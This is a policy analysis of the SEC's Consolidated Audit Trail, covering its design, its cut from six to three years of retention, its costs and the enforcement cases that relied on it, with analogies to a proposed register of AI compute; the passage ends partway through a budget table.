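The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) is a single database of order and trade reports from exchanges and brokers. Regulators can search it themselves, whereas they have to request the files that brokers and auditors keep. The exchanges and FINRA, which jointly own the database, originally had to keep six years of data. Since March 2026, the SEC has let them delete almost all of it after three years, although the SEC generally has five years to bring a fraud case.

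### From blue sheets to one database

For several decades, regulators who wanted to know who had traded a stock sent brokers a questionnaire printed on blue paper, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In the late 1980s, an electronic version replaced the paper, and regulators still use these "electronic blue sheets". They cover only completed trades, so they are poorly suited to detecting spoofing, in which a trader places orders to move the price and cancels them before they execute.

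Two later systems did record orders. In a 1996 settlement, the SEC required FINRA's predecessor to build an audit trail for Nasdaq stocks, and that audit trail later grew to cover all exchange-listed stocks. In 2000 the SEC required a group of options exchanges to build one for options. Anyone following a trader across both markets still had to merge data in different formats, often with no shared identifier to show that two records concerned the same order. The SEC wrote in 2016 that regulators could spend days or months getting such data into a usable form.

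On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail 20 days later, on 26 May, according to the timeline on its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* page. The crash made the need for the rule obvious, but the SEC had probably started work on it earlier, since 20 days is very little time to draft such a rule.

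The SEC adopted Rule 613 in July 2012. The rule left the CAT's design to the exchanges and FINRA, which had to submit a joint plan. The SEC approved that plan in November 2016, and brokers began reporting in phases in 2020. FINRA switched off the older stock audit trail in September 2021. The exchanges declared the CAT fully implemented on 15 July 2024, fourteen years after the SEC first proposed it. A regulator that wanted a central database of AI compute would need some other arrangement while it was being built.

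### How the CAT follows one order

Each firm reports only its own handling of an order, which includes receiving it, sending it on, changing it, cancelling it or executing it. A central processor, FINRA CAT, then joins the reports by a method the plan calls a "daisy chain". Each firm gives the order its own identifier, and when it passes the order on, it reports an identifier that the next firm will report too.

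Suppose a customer orders 500 shares and the broker sends the order to an exchange. The exchange fills 300 shares before the customer cancels the rest. With invented identifiers, the reports might look like this:

| Who reports | Event | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Broker | Receives an order for 500 shares | B17 |
| Broker | Sends the order to the exchange | B17, R42 |
| Exchange | Receives the order | R42, X88 |
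| Exchange | Executes 300 shares | X88 |
| Broker | Receives the customer's cancellation | B17 |
| Exchange | Cancels the remaining 200 shares | X88 |

B17 links the broker's reports to each other, X88 links the exchange's, and R42 links the two sets, so the processor can give all six events a single order ID. If the broker had reported R24 instead of R42, the chain would have split in two, and nobody could have told from the exchange's half which customer bought the 300 shares.

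The processor therefore checks the reports and sends errors back to the firms. Regulators now get corrected and linked data six days after the trading day, up from five before the SEC extended the deadline in March 2026. The old stock trail took eight days. Until recently the processor also produced a provisional set of links by the evening after the trading day. Because doing this every day cost $2 million to $3 million a year, regulators now have to request the provisional links, at an estimated $8,000 to $12,000 each time.

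The exchanges told the SEC that over a recent year firms reported 0.82% of events late, and that only 0.07% of events needed relinking as a result. They asked to stop relinking late data altogether, but the SEC refused, reasoning that even a small share of broken chains could distort an analysis if the missing events were important.

### A customer code without a name

The plan originally required brokers to report who their customers were, including their social security numbers, dates of birth and addresses. Critics feared that hackers would target a database of every American investor and that the government could use it for surveillance, and the SEC removed the personal details in stages. In March 2020 it excused the exchanges from collecting social security numbers, full dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it excused them from collecting the names, addresses and birth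 years of people in the United States. An amendment of January 2026 ended the collection of these details for all other customers, including companies and foreign customers, and required the exchanges to delete the names, addresses and birth dates they already held. The SEC expected that amendment to save $7 million to $9 million a year.

The CAT still gives each customer a code that stays the same across brokers. A regulator can see that one person traded through three firms, but must ask a broker for the person's name, usually through a blue sheet request. The exchanges have raised the possibility of dropping the code as well.

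Critics still object to the CAT after the removal of names. In November 2026, Chris Iacovella, head of the American Securities Association, a trade group, said the CAT had long been "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", according to Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026). A class action in a federal court in Texas, *Davidson v. Atkins*, disputes the SEC's authority to require the database at all. In February 2026 the court agreed to keep the case on hold until 15 July, and it appears not to have ruled by early December.

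A shared customer code would suit AI compute fairly well. If the three providers that unknowingly shared one training run had reported their chip hours under the same code, a regulator could have added up the hours and asked for the customer's name only once the total was high enough. The code would protect privacy less than it does for stocks, because millions of people buy shares but few companies rent thousands of AI chips at once. A well-informed reader could probably identify many of those companies from the size of their usage.

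### Six years, then five, then three

Rule 17a-1 is the exchanges' counterpart to the brokers' Rule 17a-4. It requires exchanges and FINRA to keep a copy of every document they make or receive in the course of their business for at least five years, and to keep it easily accessible for the first two. Rule 613 also required the CAT to hold its data for at least five years, with all of it searchable without manual retrieval. The exchanges' plan extended this to six years. The reason for the extra year is unclear, though brokers also keep their blotters for six years.

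The SEC then shortened the period twice in less than six months. The SEC's *Order Granting Conditional Exemptive Relief* (2025), issued on 30 September, made the first cut as an interim step while SEC staff reviewed the whole system. The exchanges proposed the second cut in December 2025 through CAT LLC, the company they jointly own. The SEC approved it on 27 March 2026 in *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026).

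| Data | Original plan | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and trades in general | 6 years, searchable throughout | 5 years, in slow archive storage after 3 | 3 years, searchable throughout |
| Options market makers' quotes | 6 years | 1 year | 6 months |
| Public feed of options quotes | 6 years | 5 years | 6 months |
| Interim versions of processed data | 6 years, in archive storage after 15 days | 15 days | 15 days |

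These are minimum periods. The processor may delete older data but does not have to.

The CAT never held six years of brokers' reports under the original plan, because brokers only started reporting in 2020 and the oldest reports would not have turned six until 2026. In September 2025 the database was still growing towards the six-year limit, and the exchanges had to pay to store more each month.

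### An exemption for the exchanges, and none for brokers

The CAT legally counts as a facility of each exchange, so Rule 17a-1 requires the exchanges to keep its data for at least five years. A general limit of five years met that requirement, so in September 2025 the exchanges needed an exemption only to delete market makers' quotes after one year and interim data after 15 days. Because three years is less than the rule requires, the SEC had to exempt the exchanges for all the CAT data that the amended plan no longer required them to keep.

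That exemption covers only data inside the CAT. Rule 17a-1 still applies to CAT data that an exchange uses in its own surveillance system. The exchanges also wanted the plan to state that it overrode Rule 17a-1, but the SEC struck out those words. The plan is a contract among the exchanges, and they cannot use it to exempt themselves from a federal rule.

The Financial Information Forum (FIF), an industry group, argued that if the CAT could drop data after three years, the SEC should make clear that brokers need not keep the data they reported any longer than that either. The SEC saw no need for this because the amendment had not changed brokers' duties. Brokers already have to keep the information they report to the CAT for at least three years under Rule 17a-4, according to guidance from the exchanges.

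### Twenty-eight times the expected data

The volume of data was the main reason for the cuts. The 2016 plan projected that the CAT would grow to a little over 29 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). By late 2025 the exchanges projected 820 to 830 petabytes for that year, more than 28 times as much. The forecast had been over 1,000 petabytes a few months earlier, and the first round of deletions may explain part of the drop. Storage made up about 40% of the monthly cloud bill.

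The planners had expected the CAT to take in about 58 billion records a day, or 14.6 trillion a year. It took in 109 trillion events in 2022, 116 trillion in 2023 and 154 trillion in 2024, which is roughly 610 billion per trading day.

Much of the excess came from options. A single stock can have hundreds of listed options, with different prices and expiry dates. Market makers, firms that continuously offer to buy and sell, adjust their quotes for many of these options whenever the stock's price changes. The SEC's staff calculated that the public feed carried a median of 8.8 billion options quotes a day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion in March 2025. Market makers' quotes now account for about 98% of the events that options exchanges report and 44% of all transaction volume in the CAT. The public feed, a separate set of data, accounts for 25% of storage costs.

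AI compute logs could reach the same scale. At one reading per chip per second, about 7 million chips would match the CAT's daily intake in 2024. The planners' error is a good reason to specify in any compute rule how often providers must take readings, and to revisit that frequency once real volumes are known.

There is a good case for deleting the bulky classes of data early, because most of this material is also kept elsewhere. Corrected data replace interim data within days, and the SEC understood that nobody had used the old interim data in nearly five years. The exchanges can get the public options feed from other sources. Options exchanges must still keep market makers' quotes for five years under Rule 17a-1, outside the CAT, so the SEC can ask them for older quotes.

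### Deletion or cold storage?

CAT LLC estimated that the storage changes together would save $23.5 million to $32 million a year in cloud fees. That is $6.5 million to $9 million more than it expected from the September 2025 version. Making the changes would have a one-time cost of at most $265,000.

Deleting orders and trades older than three years accounts for only part of the total saving, an estimated $8.8 million to $12 million a year. Moving them to archive storage after three years and deleting them after five, as the SEC had allowed in September, would have saved $7.2 million to $9.8 million. Deleting them at three years instead therefore saves another $1.6 million to $2.2 million, or about $2 million a year, a little over 1% of the CAT's 2026 budget. On these estimates, the exchanges could have kept two more years of orders and trades in an archive and still achieved about 93% of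 the total saving.

FIF had calculated a similar difference of $2.0 million to $2.8 million from the published proposal, and asked CAT LLC for its own figure. In its order, the SEC notes that CAT LLC did not specifically state one, although the order includes both estimates needed to calculate it.

SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, asked the SEC to consider cold storage, which would still let regulators get old data after a reasonable delay. It supported cutting the cost of old data but feared that deletion would only shift the cost to its members. Regulators who could no longer find a four-year-old order in the CAT would ask brokers for it, and brokers would have to search their own files. The industry also wants the SEC to retire the blue sheets, which partly duplicate the CAT, but gaps in the CAT's history are a reason to keep them.

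The SEC replied that it did not expect many more requests to brokers, because regulators have less need for old data, and that the savings would justify any increase. In discussing the storage changes, the SEC did not explain why an archive would have been inadequate, which is the weakest part of the decision. SIFMA had suggested something close to the arrangement the SEC itself had approved in September, not the expensive option of keeping everything searchable for six years.

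In the same order, the SEC decided that ending the relinking of late reports would save too little, an extra $1.5 million to $2 million a year, to justify the harm to its data. Yet it accepted almost the same saving as a reason to let the exchanges delete two years of linked orders and trades. The cases differ somewhat, because broken links would affect the recent data that regulators use most. But deletion is permanent, while an analyst can sometimes repair a broken link by hand.

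### What an investigator could still find after four years

The SEC also argued that the deleted data could still be obtained from other sources, though slightly less efficiently. This is largely true for completed trades, but for orders it depends on where the order went.

| Evidence four years later | Who must still have it under the minimum periods |
|---|---|
| A completed purchase or sale | The broker, in its blotter (6 years) |
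| An order that reached an exchange, including its cancellation | The exchange, under Rule 17a-1 (5 years) |
| When the broker received the order, and on what terms | Possibly nobody, since an order ticket may go after 3 years |
| An order that the customer cancelled before it reached an exchange | Possibly nobody |
| The links between the firms' records | Nobody, so investigators would have to rebuild them |

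The broker could destroy the ticket for the earlier 200-share order from 2 March 2029. The exchanges may now delete the CAT's history of that order at about the same time, because both retention periods are three years. Under the original plan, the CAT would have kept the order's time and terms until 2032, even if the broker had destroyed the ticket as soon as Rule 17a-4 allowed.

The blue sheets cannot fill that gap because they contain no orders. Investigators could still ask each exchange and broker for whatever records it had kept and match them by hand, but the SEC created the CAT to end that slow, error-prone work.

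Regulators can also keep old data by downloading it before the exchanges delete it. The SEC mentioned this option in its order and added that staff could keep the data in full or in a shortened form. This works well for an investigation already under way, but as a general policy it would shift storage costs to the SEC and leave copies of sensitive trading data in more places.

### Cases that arrive after the data has gone

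The SEC acknowledged that its staff use trading data more than three years old in examinations, enforcement and economic research, and it cited the limitation period as a reason they need to.

The periods differ by remedy. The SEC generally has five years to seek a penalty for fraud. Since January 2021 it has had ten years to seek disgorgement, a court order to give up illegal profits, where the defendant acted with "scienter", meaning roughly that the defendant knew or recklessly ignored that the conduct was deceptive. For other violations, the limit for disgorgement is five years. Palikaras (2026), in *Public Comment on the Consolidated Audit Trail Data Storage Amendment*, sets these periods against the new retention rule and adds the six years that prosecutors have for criminal securities fraud. For a manipulative order placed on 2 March 2026, the dates would be roughly as follows:

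| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Exchanges may delete the order from the CAT | March 2029 |
| SEC's time to seek a penalty runs out | March 2031 |
| Prosecutors' time to charge securities fraud runs out | March 2032 |
| SEC's time to recover profits from knowing fraud runs out | March 2036 |

Under the September 2025 version, the exchanges could have deleted the order in March 2031, when the period for penalties ended. The original six-year rule would have required them to keep it until the deadline for criminal charges.

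Palikaras, a co-founder of the technology company BlueLedger AI, wants the CAT to keep orders and trades for seven years. His letter lists cases that took far longer than three years to finish, including that of the trader Navinder Sarao. US prosecutors charged Sarao in 2015 with spoofing around the time of the flash crash, and a court sentenced him in 2020.

These examples are weaker than they look. The CAT does not cover the futures that Sarao traded, the bond deals in the Goldman Sachs case, or the metals and Treasury futures in the JPMorgan spoofing case. The time to a sentence or settlement is also the wrong measure, because investigators collect most trading records near the start of a case. Prosecutors brought charges over the collapse of the investment firm Archegos about a year after the events, when a three-year database would still have held the trades. A better example from the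 list is the insider trading case against Mathew Martoma of the hedge fund SAC Capital, who traded in 2008 and faced charges in 2012. Even there, the letter omits the most important date, when investigators first asked for the trades.

The three-year retention period is still shorter than the time the SEC has to bring a case. If the SEC receives a tip about manipulation that happened four years ago, it has one year left to seek a penalty and six to recover the profits, but the best record of the orders may be gone before it opens a case.

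### What the query count measures

The exchanges counted searches to show that regulators rarely need old data. From January to November 2025, regulators made 38,028 requests through a search tool called DIVER, and 750 of them (2%) concerned trades more than three years old. The SEC cited this figure along with its own experience that regulators use the first three years of data most.

Palikaras objects that the count misses evidence that becomes useful only later. A strange pattern of orders may seem meaningless until a whistleblower comes forward or a bankruptcy occurs, so a low count today cannot show how useful the data will be in 2030. He adds that the same reasoning would justify destroying audit workpapers, which hardly anyone reads in their sixth year. His letter reached the SEC on 17 April 2026, three weeks after the approval, so the order contains no reply to it.

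The objection is sound, and the SEC has accepted a version of it before. When it penalized JPMorgan for deleting 47 million messages, it called the effect on its investigations unknowable. The count has other limits. It covers one search tool, while the SEC's staff and the exchanges also query the CAT directly and extract data in bulk. The SEC had already given the exchanges permission to retire DIVER. In 2025 the oldest data came from the years when brokers were still joining the system, so there was less of it to search.

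Still, the low 2% share is reasonable evidence that old data do not need to be instantly searchable, which supports archiving the data more than deleting them. At the 2025 rate, regulators would make about 820 requests a year for older trades. If an archive costs about $2 million a year more than deletion, keeping the data costs around $2,400 per request, and less if other tools account for more requests. The SEC was willing to pay several times that for each set of provisional links.

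Palikaras also claims that archiving seven years of data would cost less than deleting everything after three, but this is unlikely. His saving depends on compressing the data and negotiating a bigger discount from Amazon, and the exchanges could also do both with three years of data. He also compares the cheapest storage tier with the most expensive, which costs about 23 times as much, but the CAT already moves files to a cheaper tier when nobody has read them for 30 days, and to an even cheaper one after 90.

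His more modest point still holds. Keeping data in the archive for two more years costs about $2 million a year, or roughly $1 million for each extra year of data. If volumes stayed the same, keeping orders and trades for ten years, the longest disgorgement period, would cost perhaps $6 million to $8 million a year more than deleting them after three. Whether that is worth paying depends on how many cases need data that old, which is hard to know. Keeping the data for five years, to match the period for penalties, would cost so little that the SEC should have had a better reason for refusing.

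### How easily a period can change

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the CAT itself with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data to the SEC or a company it chose, under a new Rule 17a-26. Anyone may comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

The proposal would also require firms to keep most of their business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time, because a linked history is misleading if differences between firms' clocks put events in the wrong order. Firms would have to keep the logs showing that their clocks met this standard for at least three years, so the evidence that a timestamp was accurate could be deleted as early as the timestamp itself.

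The SEC intends to preserve the CAT's function, which few of the firms and regulators involved want to lose. FINRA (2026) told the SEC in June that the database plays an essential role in supervising the markets. But repealing Rule 613 would remove the five-year retention minimum, which is still in the rulebook even though the exchanges no longer follow it.

The CAT's six-year retention period was in a plan that the SEC could amend by order, whereas the seven-year period for auditors is fixed by statute. The CAT's period fell to three years when storage became expensive. That flexibility was useful because nobody in 2012 could have predicted the billions of quotes from market makers. For compute records, legislators could set a minimum period for the small part that investigators are most likely to need, such as daily chip hours by customer, and tie it to the limitation period. They could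 let the regulator set and shorten the period for second-by-second readings once it knew how much storage the readings took up and how often anyone used them.

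## Have the records helped regulators catch misconduct?

The case for storing order data for more than three years depends on what regulators achieve with them. Records could deter people from breaking the law, reveal unreported misconduct, or help prove a case that began with other evidence. The clearest evidence that records reveal misconduct comes from a handful of cases in which the SEC credited the CAT. Records also plainly help prove cases, but it is much harder to tell whether they deter anyone.

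### The Billimek case

Lawrence Billimek, a trader at the asset manager Nuveen, sent its funds' orders to brokers. Nuveen's largest orders moved share prices, so anyone who knew about them in advance could profit by trading first, which is known as front-running. From September 2016 to August 2022, Billimek tipped off Alan Williams, a retired trader in Oregon. Williams made at least $47.3 million, according to the SEC's (2022) complaint, filed on 14 December 2022.

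The complaint gives a minute-by-minute account of their trading in a California drinks company on 8 July 2022. The last column of the table below shows who would normally hold each record.

| Time | Event | Likely record holder |
|---|---|---|
| 9:58–9:59 | Williams exchanges texts with a prepaid phone | Phone company |
| 10:00–10:32 | Williams buys 69,000 shares | Williams's broker |
| 10:19–10:33 | More texts | Phone company |
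| 10:35–10:43 | Nuveen's funds buy at least 64,343 shares | Nuveen and its brokers |
| 10:43 | More texts; Williams sells all 69,000 shares | Phone company and Williams's broker |

Williams did this three times that day and made about $169,900.

Williams's broker could see that he was remarkably successful, but not that Nuveen's orders came just after his. Nuveen's brokers had no reason to examine his account. The CAT held both sets of trades, and SEC staff used it to uncover Williams's trading and work out how he profited, according to the SEC's (2022) announcement of the charges.

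The SEC found 1,697 cases in which Williams traded the same stock as the funds, on the same day and in the same direction, opening his position before their trades and closing it afterwards. It estimated the odds of so much overlap by chance at less than one in a trillion. His win rate on these trades was 97%, while his monthly win rate before the scheme had ranged from under 20% to over 70%.

ThinkAdvisor (2025) reported that legal experts have said the SEC would not have uncovered such a scheme without the CAT. That is probably too strong, since a colleague could have reported Billimek. The complaint's examples are also all completed trades, so once investigators had both names, they could have requested the same information from brokers through the older blue sheets. The hard part was picking out Williams. Many insider trading cases concern a single event, such as a merger, so investigators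 can look for people who bought the stock just before the announcement. Billimek's tips covered hundreds of companies, so investigators had no such starting point.

The CAT has held trading data only since 2020, according to SIFMA's *Government in the Dark*, so the SEC must have obtained the data on the complaint's trades from 25 October 2016 elsewhere. Rule 17a-4 would have allowed a broker to destroy its order tickets for that day from 25 October 2019 and its blotter entries from 25 October 2022, seven weeks before the SEC sued. The SEC could have brought a case on the later trades alone, but with less evidence of when the scheme began and how much Williams had made.

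### From suspicious trades to proof

Trading data could show that Williams knew Nuveen's plans, but not who had told him. The SEC used evidence from outside the CAT to link him to Billimek. Over five months, one prepaid phone sent 1,465 texts, 1,460 of them to Williams. A Google account associated with Billimek had searched for the phone's network 22 times. Another prepaid phone was regularly in about the same place as Billimek's own phone. Williams had also transferred at least $540,000 to Billimek's bank account.

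Both men pleaded guilty in 2023. Billimek received nearly six years in prison, and Williams, who cooperated with prosecutors, received one year, according to ThinkAdvisor.

Brokers' emails and auditors' workpapers more often serve as evidence in cases that have already begun. Some investigations, for example, had to proceed without JPMorgan messages that had been deleted. Inspectors can also find failings by reading workpapers, which is presumably why some auditors rewrote theirs before an inspection.

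### Later cases that used the CAT

The SEC has credited the CAT in at least three more cases. In one, Robert Brian Thompson, who supervised banks for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, traded on confidential information about them. In October 2023 he bought $678,000 of one bank's stock hours before it announced good results, and made $79,346. In January 2024 he made $505,527 from options on another bank that was about to disclose large losses, according to the SEC (2024). Banking Dive reported that the Justice Department counted 69 trades from October 2020 to February 2024, with profits of about $771,678. Thompson had falsely declared on his annual disclosure forms that he owned no shares in any publicly traded financial institution, but his brokers reported his trades to the CAT regardless of what he disclosed.

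The case against Zachary Stevenson, a Florida trader, is the best argument for keeping records of orders as well as trades. The SEC (2024) found that between April 2022 and January 2024, he bought or sold thinly traded stocks and then placed orders he did not intend to execute, which narrowed the gap between the best prices offered by buyers and sellers. He closed his position at a profit, then cancelled the orders. He made $381,718 and agreed to repay it with interest and pay a $150,000 penalty, without admitting or denying the findings.

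Blue sheets would have shown Stevenson's profitable trades but not the cancelled orders that made them profitable. He also spread his activity over several brokers, so any one firm's records might have contained only part of the pattern. The CAT's customer code could have connected his own accounts to each other, but not to the accounts he sometimes used in other people's names.

Dropping the code would save $6.5 million to $9 million a year in cloud costs, according to CAT LLC (2026). The SEC has kept the code and described it as "one of the critical innovations of the CAT".

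The fastest case involved Justin Chen and Jun Zhen, who worked for a company that helps clients file documents with the SEC. The SEC (2025) alleges that they read announcements of mergers and earnings before publication, traded on them at least 13 times between January and June 2025, and made over $2 million. Prosecutors charged them on 28 June, and the SEC sued in August.

The SEC wrote that staff used the CAT to "uncover" the schemes of Williams and Stevenson, but to "analyze" suspicious trading by Thompson, Chen and Zhen. The last two investigations began in the SEC's Market Abuse Unit, but something other than the CAT may have prompted them. Williams's profits make up about 94% of the roughly $50 million at issue in the SEC's four cases, so the evidence that the CAT catches large frauds rests mostly on one investigation.

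### Could regulators have managed without it?

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, wants the SEC to abolish the CAT. It argues that regulators reconstructed the 2010 flash crash and caught those responsible with the data they already had. This is a fair objection to justifying the CAT mainly by the crash. But Navinder Sarao's spoofing around that time was in futures, which the CAT doesn't cover, so his case is weak evidence on whether regulators need the CAT to catch stock manipulators.

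The SEC had also concluded that its data were not good enough to fully reconstruct the stock markets' order books for that day. Better Markets (2026), a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, accepts that brokers and bodies such as FINRA already held the data, but argues that the SEC could not see the whole market unless the data were in one place. The Billimek case supports that argument. Better Markets also writes of tracking trades in real time. The CAT has a six-day delay, but this hardly matters for a scheme that lasts six years.

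FINRA says its old stock audit trail received no orders or trades directly from exchanges and left out orders that exchange market makers placed for themselves. FINRA made separate agreements with each exchange to fill some of these gaps. It says the CAT has "undoubtedly" strengthened the detection of fraud, insider trading and manipulation in stocks. FINRA has an interest in this conclusion because its subsidiary operates the CAT, but the gaps it describes would have made someone like Williams harder to find.

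### How long cases take

The delay between an offence and the first charges indicates how old the records may be when a regulator needs them. Artur Khachatryan settled charges in December 2025 over a spoofing scheme that made about $373,885, according to the SEC (2025). The scheme ran from January 2022 to January 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Medical Resident Settles SEC Stock Manipulation Suit* (2025). In August 2026 the SEC (2026) sued Frank Cerisano over alleged spoofing from May 2021 to April 2025 that made about $1.1 million. The dates for Sarao come from Palikaras.

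| Case | Conduct | First charges | Delay from first offence | Delay from last offence | Main trading evidence | CAT's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billimek and Williams | Sept 2016–Aug 2022 | Dec 2022 | 6 years 3 months | 4 months | Trades | Credited |
| Thompson | Oct 2020–Feb 2024 | Nov 2024 | 4 years 1 month | 9 months | Trades | Credited |
| Stevenson | Apr 2022–Jan 2024 | Dec 2024 | 2 years 8 months | 11 months | Orders and trades | Credited |
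| Chen and Zhen | Jan–June 2025 | June 2025 | About 5 months | Under 1 month | Trades | Credited |
| Khachatryan | Jan 2022–Jan 2024 | Dec 2025 | 3 years 11 months | 1 year 11 months | Orders and trades | Unclear |
| Cerisano | May 2021–Apr 2025 | Aug 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 1 year 4 months | Orders and trades | Unclear |
| Sarao | 2009–May 2010 | Apr 2015 | About 6 years | 4 years 11 months | Orders and trades | None (futures) |

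The delay before charges depends heavily on whether it is counted from the first offence or the last. In five of the seven cases, charges came more than three years after the first offence, but only in Sarao's did they come more than three years after the last. Palikaras mixes the two measures in his argument for longer retention. He counts from the earliest conduct in 2008 for JPMorgan's futures spoofing case, but from the firm's collapse in March 2021 for the Archegos case.

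A three-year limit would usually preserve records from the end of a long scheme but not the beginning. When the SEC sued Cerisano, more than half of the alleged scheme was over three years old, so the exchanges could already have deleted the early orders from the CAT. Investigators had probably collected the data by then, but in a case that starts late, losing early orders could make it harder to calculate a defendant's full profits.

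Seven hand-picked cases cannot show the typical delay. They leave out schemes that nobody discovered and investigations that ended without charges, possibly because the records no longer existed. The CAT cases are also biased towards short delays, because someone who started spoofing in 2022 can appear in the table only if charges followed within about four years. Charges can take longer than that. In May 2026, for example, the SEC (2026) charged 21 people over an alleged decade-long insider trading scheme. A regulator setting a retention period would need the dates of every case it opened, including when investigators first asked for trading data.

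### Do the records deter anyone?

Williams kept front-running for about two years after brokers began reporting to the CAT. Chen and Zhen allegedly started in January 2025, after the SEC had publicly credited the CAT in three cases. Thompson traded despite working as a bank supervisor.

These examples show that the CAT does not deter everyone, but they don't reveal how many people it has deterred, because people who decide not to break the law are not charged. Some offenders seem to respond to surveillance by hiding better. Stevenson used several brokers to avoid detection, and someone set up the first prepaid phone in the Billimek case on about 30 August 2016, shortly before the scheme began.

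Because brokers joined the CAT in phases, a researcher might be able to measure deterrence by comparing suspicious trading at firms that had begun reporting and firms that had not, before and after each phase. If the reports deterred people, suspicious trading should have fallen first at the firms that joined early. The researcher would need comparable data from before each firm joined, and would have to account for customers moving their schemes to firms that were not yet reporting.

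Outsiders would struggle to do such a study. SIFMA has complained that the public cannot review CAT data, according to Global Relay's *SEC charges Richmond Federal Reserve supervisor with insider trading*. Releasing anonymized extracts to researchers would help, although a trader's pattern of orders could reveal their identity.

### When the entries are wrong

A front-running case depends on showing which trades came first. On the morning of 8 July 2022, Williams finished buying at 10:32 and Nuveen's funds started at 10:35. If his broker's clock had been four minutes fast, his last purchases would have appeared to come after the funds' first. With 1,697 matching trades, the SEC could have tolerated some random clock errors, but a clock that was always wrong by the same amount would have been a bigger problem. In a case built on a single trade, even one error might have been enough to make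 the case fail.

The CAT receives so much data that even a small error rate affects many records. It received an average of 788 billion events a day in the first quarter of 2026, according to CAT LLC. The exchanges said that firms reported 0.82% of events late in an earlier year. At that rate, about 6.5 billion events a day would now arrive late. Most late reports are probably accurate, and the processor can add them to the right chain. But an investigator who searches too early may see an order without its cancellation, or a cancellation without its order.

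FINRA did not retire its old audit trail until the CAT had met standards of accuracy and reliability, according to the SEC. Maintaining that accuracy costs money, and CAT LLC calculated that cutting the time for linking and correcting reports from four days to two would save $6 million to $8 million a year. Firms would still have had a day to fix a broken link, but they would have received no feedback on whether the repair had worked. Brokers objected to the compliance costs, and the SEC did not adopt the change.

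Keeping records longer does not correct errors in them, and errors become harder to check as the records age. If a time in the CAT looks wrong, an investigator can compare it with the broker's order ticket, so keeping CAT data for seven years would be more useful if brokers also had to keep the tickets that long.

Errors could do more damage in a register of AI compute than in trading records, because there would be fewer events to reveal a pattern. Williams repeated his scheme so often that the SEC could have missed hundreds of his trades and still noticed him. A developer that splits a training run among three providers may do it only once. If one provider entered the wrong customer code, the recorded total could stay below the reporting threshold, and there might be no later run to expose the mistake.

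## What do the three mandates cost, and what would compute logs cost to keep?

Storage makes up less than half the cost of the securities mandates. Brokers spend far more on staff time than on storage, and most of the CAT's budget pays for processing, software and people. A log of AI compute would probably follow the same pattern, so its cost would depend less on how many years it covered than on what it recorded and how quickly it had to be searchable.

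### Brokers' time

Federal agencies have to estimate how much work their record-keeping rules create. The latest estimate for Rule 17a-4 is 4,772,698 hours a year across 3,298 brokers, according to a December notice from the SEC, *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request; Extension* (2025).

Each broker spends an estimated 254 hours a year, or a little over six working weeks, preserving its general books and records. The 2,424 brokers with retail customers each spend about 1,623 more hours on those customers' account records. Work on these account records makes up 82% of the hours across all brokers. A typical retail broker therefore needs slightly more than one full-time employee to comply with the rule.

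The SEC values this staff time at $78 an hour, the cost of a compliance clerk including overheads. That comes to about $20,000 a year for a broker without retail customers and $146,000 for a broker with them. The industry total is about $372 million.

The notice itself gives a total of "[$699] million", which is almost certainly a mistake. The calculation multiplies $78 by 9,983,015 hours, which is more than twice the number of hours given elsewhere in the notice. Even with that number, the product would be $779 million. The square brackets suggest that someone forgot to update a draft.

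Storage, including space, hardware and software, costs the average broker $5,000 a year and the whole industry $16.5 million, about 4% of the combined cost of labor and storage. Recorded phone calls take up much more room than emails, but keeping them costs each of the few derivatives dealers that must do so only about $2,000 a year for servers and equipment.

These averages are rough. SEC staff based the storage figure on their experience and conversations with people in the industry, and it covers one-office brokers as well as the largest banks. JPMorgan, which accidentally erased messages from 8,700 mailboxes, must spend far more than $5,000. But the figures would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 20 for storage to cost as much as labor.

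### What the estimates leave out

The Rule 17a-4 estimate covers only keeping records. Making them under Rule 17a-3 takes another 9.8 million hours a year, about twice as long as keeping them, according to the SEC's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension*.

Start-up work also drops out of the estimates over time. The Rule 17a-4 estimate fell by 4.5 million hours, or almost half, at its 2025 renewal. The number of brokers had fallen by only 6%, so most of the drop occurred because the SEC stopped counting the initial work of complying with the requirements for retail customers. Anyone who used the current estimate to budget for a new mandate would underestimate the work required in its first few years.

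The 2022 amendments add little to the SEC's estimate. The SEC allows one hour for each of about 100 new brokers to arrange for an officer or outside company to promise access to the records, and 100 hours for one cloud company to review and sign its own undertaking. The SEC's notice doesn't estimate how much brokers save by no longer running a separate WORM system, although the duplicate copies had been their main complaint.

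It also leaves out the cost of noncompliance. The SEC's sweep over unrecorded messages led to $2.3 billion in penalties, equal to about six years of the industry's estimated labor cost under Rule 17a-4, although some of the firms that paid were not brokers.

Brokers' own accounts don't fill these gaps. Brokers report "regulatory fees and expenses", which include FINRA fees and exchange dues, but SEC staff caution that this figure covers only one part of the burden of regulation.

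### One hour for each audit client

The SEC's 2003 estimate for auditors is far smaller, at 15,000 hours and $1.65 million in total. The SEC assumed that Rule 2-06 would add no more than one hour of work for each public company audited, at $110 an hour. Spread over 850 accounting firms, the total is about 18 hours and $1,900 per firm.

The estimate for brokers includes all the time they spend preserving records, while the estimate for auditors covers only the work that the rule added. The SEC reasoned that auditors already had to create workpapers and decide what to do with each one, so the rule merely delayed the workpapers' disposal.

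One commenter predicted an "enormous" burden on small accounting firms, some of which might stop auditing public companies. Another thought a proper records system would pay for itself at a firm of any size.

The SEC did concede that one cost grows with the retention period, because firms may have to pay to keep old files readable as technology changes. Seven years is long enough for a compute provider to replace its chips and monitoring software at least once. To keep old logs readable for investigators, the provider would need to keep a description of each format for as long as it kept the data, which costs little if it does so from the start.

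### The CAT's budget

The CAT's costs are easier to measure because the exchanges publish a budget. They are also the clearest example of a forecast gone wrong.

| Forecast or budget | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| SEC's forecast in 2016 | $55.8 million |
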